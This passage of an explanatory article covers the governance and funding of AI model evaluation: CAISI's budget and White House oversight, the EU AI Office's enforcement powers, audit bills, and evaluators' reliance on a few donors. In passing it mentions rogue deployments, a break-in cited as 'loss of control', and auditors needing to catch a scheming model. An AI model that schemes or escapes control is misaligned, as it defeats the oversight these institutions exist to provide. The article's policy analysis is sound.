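Reich's account of the money is slightly out of date. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress's instruction to spend "up to $10,000,000" on the center in fiscal year 2026. Epoch AI's single grant from Coefficient Giving was more than twice as large, though it may cover several years.

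The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may get more money. The administration's plan for 2027 would raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports. In June, the House Science Committee advanced his bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans hope to pass a bill giving the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 before Democrats take control of the House on January 3.

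More money would not settle who controls the center. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned a few months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who say the White House recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

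The center has also stopped publishing evaluations of how safely particular models perform. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked it to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Sen. Ted Budd's office, 2026). NIST has announced the center's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, but the guidance doesn't report how any model performed. The COVID-19 volunteers checked their results against federal data, but METR can't check its own against evaluations the center keeps private.

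### Europe's legal powers

Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can enforce rules for general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and request access that can include source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

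These powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe. It is less clear whether they cover models used only inside a company, which is where METR looked for rogue deployments.

The act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would not need an invitation from the developer, or have to keep the developer happy to retain access. This would be closer to bank supervision than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has offered.

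American states can sue AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but it usually starts after the harm and can take years.

### Who depends on whom?

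Governments still use work from the small groups. METR lists a partnership with the UK institute and technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and it belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the original US institute. These are METR's own descriptions of its work, and they don't show that its advice changed an official decision. The UK institute's use of METR's time horizons is better evidence of influence, because the institute itself reported that use.

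Governments have also recruited people from these small groups. Paul Christiano, whose nonprofit launched METR, joined the US institute and took charge of developing its tests. The small groups had helped train people whom the new institute could hire quickly.

The UK's AI Security Institute also helps independent organizations. METR built Hawk, its platform for testing AI agents, on the institute's free tool Inspect. The institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 research projects in February 2026. The programme had £27 million, including money from its partners, according to the institute.

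In 2020 the federal government could replace the volunteers by collecting the same figures from the same states. The work of public and private AI testers overlaps less. A government can share secret intelligence with its testers and act on what they find without telling the public. METR can publish a criticism of Anthropic without asking a minister whether it might discourage investment. If the UK institute took over all of METR's tests, a better-equipped organization would run them, but it might not criticize AI companies publicly as METR can.

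### From invitation to duty

Several bills would make outside checks less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. If developers have to buy audits every year, there will be a market for evaluations, and someone will have to decide which organizations may sell them.

A California bill, AB 1405, has AI auditors enroll with a state agency and gives the public a way to report misconduct by them. Enrollment would make auditors easier to find and to punish, but it would not prove that they could catch a scheming model. Another California bill, SB 813, would in its original 2025 form have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm.

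That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification without a law requiring it. It would also encourage them to choose the most lenient certifier, and encourage certifiers to be lenient, unless the state withdrew its approval from lax ones. Reich's colleagues had avoided certification because narrow tests can't support a general claim of safety. A private certifier would face the same problem, and its customers would be paying it to make that general claim.

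The White House accord of September 29, 2026, provides for outside checks, but they have no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to it. However, Altman had promised those assessments more than two weeks before he signed.

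Under another approach, the government would review models itself, without private auditors. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make government review compulsory. Under their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, the National Security Agency would examine whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

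According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, which matter for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The government may lack capacity too, and his bill allows for this by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline.

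METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much work private audits take. Four researchers spent 11 weeks (44 person-weeks) on one main question at one company. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the accord would take 264 person-weeks, or about five and a half years of work for one person. The number of people needed is manageable, but it is difficult to find ones who understand frontier AI and have no ties to the companies. A strict rule against past employment at a developer, or against free access to its models for other work, could disqualify many of today's evaluators, while a loose rule could admit consulting firms that know how to audit but have never tested an AI agent.

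Developers would most likely pay for audits required by law. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required each developer to hire its own auditor. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, so it would have to change that policy or leave these audits to others. A state could instead choose the auditors itself and pay them with fees charged to developers, so that developers couldn't reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

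### A few donors

Until such a market exists, most nonprofit evaluators and data groups rely on donations. The table shows some groups' sizes and funding sources. The sums cover different periods, and most are grants or totals, not yearly budgets.

| Group | People | Money | Main source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID Tracking Project | 30 paid staff, 300 active volunteers | $1.42 million in total | Donations | Late 2020 |
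| 1Day Sooner | A small staff; nearly 40,000 registered volunteers in 2020 | $7.1 million in grants since 2020 | Open Philanthropy among others | February 2023 |
| Epoch AI | A few dozen staff | One grant of $22.7 million | Coefficient Giving | October 2026 |
| METR | A few dozen staff | About $17 million, pledged over several years | The Audacious Project, which pools gifts from wealthy donors | 2024 |
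| Future of Life Institute | A small staff | One gift worth about $665 million | A cryptocurrency donor | 2021 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, matters far beyond Epoch AI. Reich sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it created Open Philanthropy. While visiting FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in Berkeley, he asked his hosts whether Open Philanthropy funded them, then answered himself: "It's a good bet whenever one shows up." An anecdote can't replace a count of grants, but it shows that someone who knew the field well expected the answer to be yes.

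Large grants from one source have advantages. A group can hire good people without spending half its time raising money, and a donor who understands the subject can support work that the public would find obscure. Coefficient Giving also doesn't sell AI models, so its money creates less of a conflict of interest than an AI developer's would.

Many groups could lose their funding at the same time. Coefficient Giving might change its priorities or lose money, and its main funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, might change their minds. A group that lost one of ten equal donors would have to cut a tenth of its budget. But if ten groups lost a shared donor who supplied most of their money, all ten might have to dismiss staff in the same month and then ask the same few remaining donors for help. Those donors may have relied on Coefficient Giving's judgement of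 which groups were good, and some would wonder whether it had found problems with the groups it stopped funding.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did its charitable fund, which had quickly become a large donor to AI safety. Groups that had counted on its grants had to find other money or cancel their plans. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 after it couldn't replace lost funding.

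A withdrawal of funding would not affect every group equally. METR's largest known pledge came from a different source, so its evaluations might continue while Epoch AI had to shrink. But METR measured Anthropic's acceleration partly on Epoch AI's index, which someone else would then have to maintain. OpenAI could do it, since it has an internal version and plenty of money, but outsiders would have to trust a developer to maintain one of the main scales for measuring its own progress.
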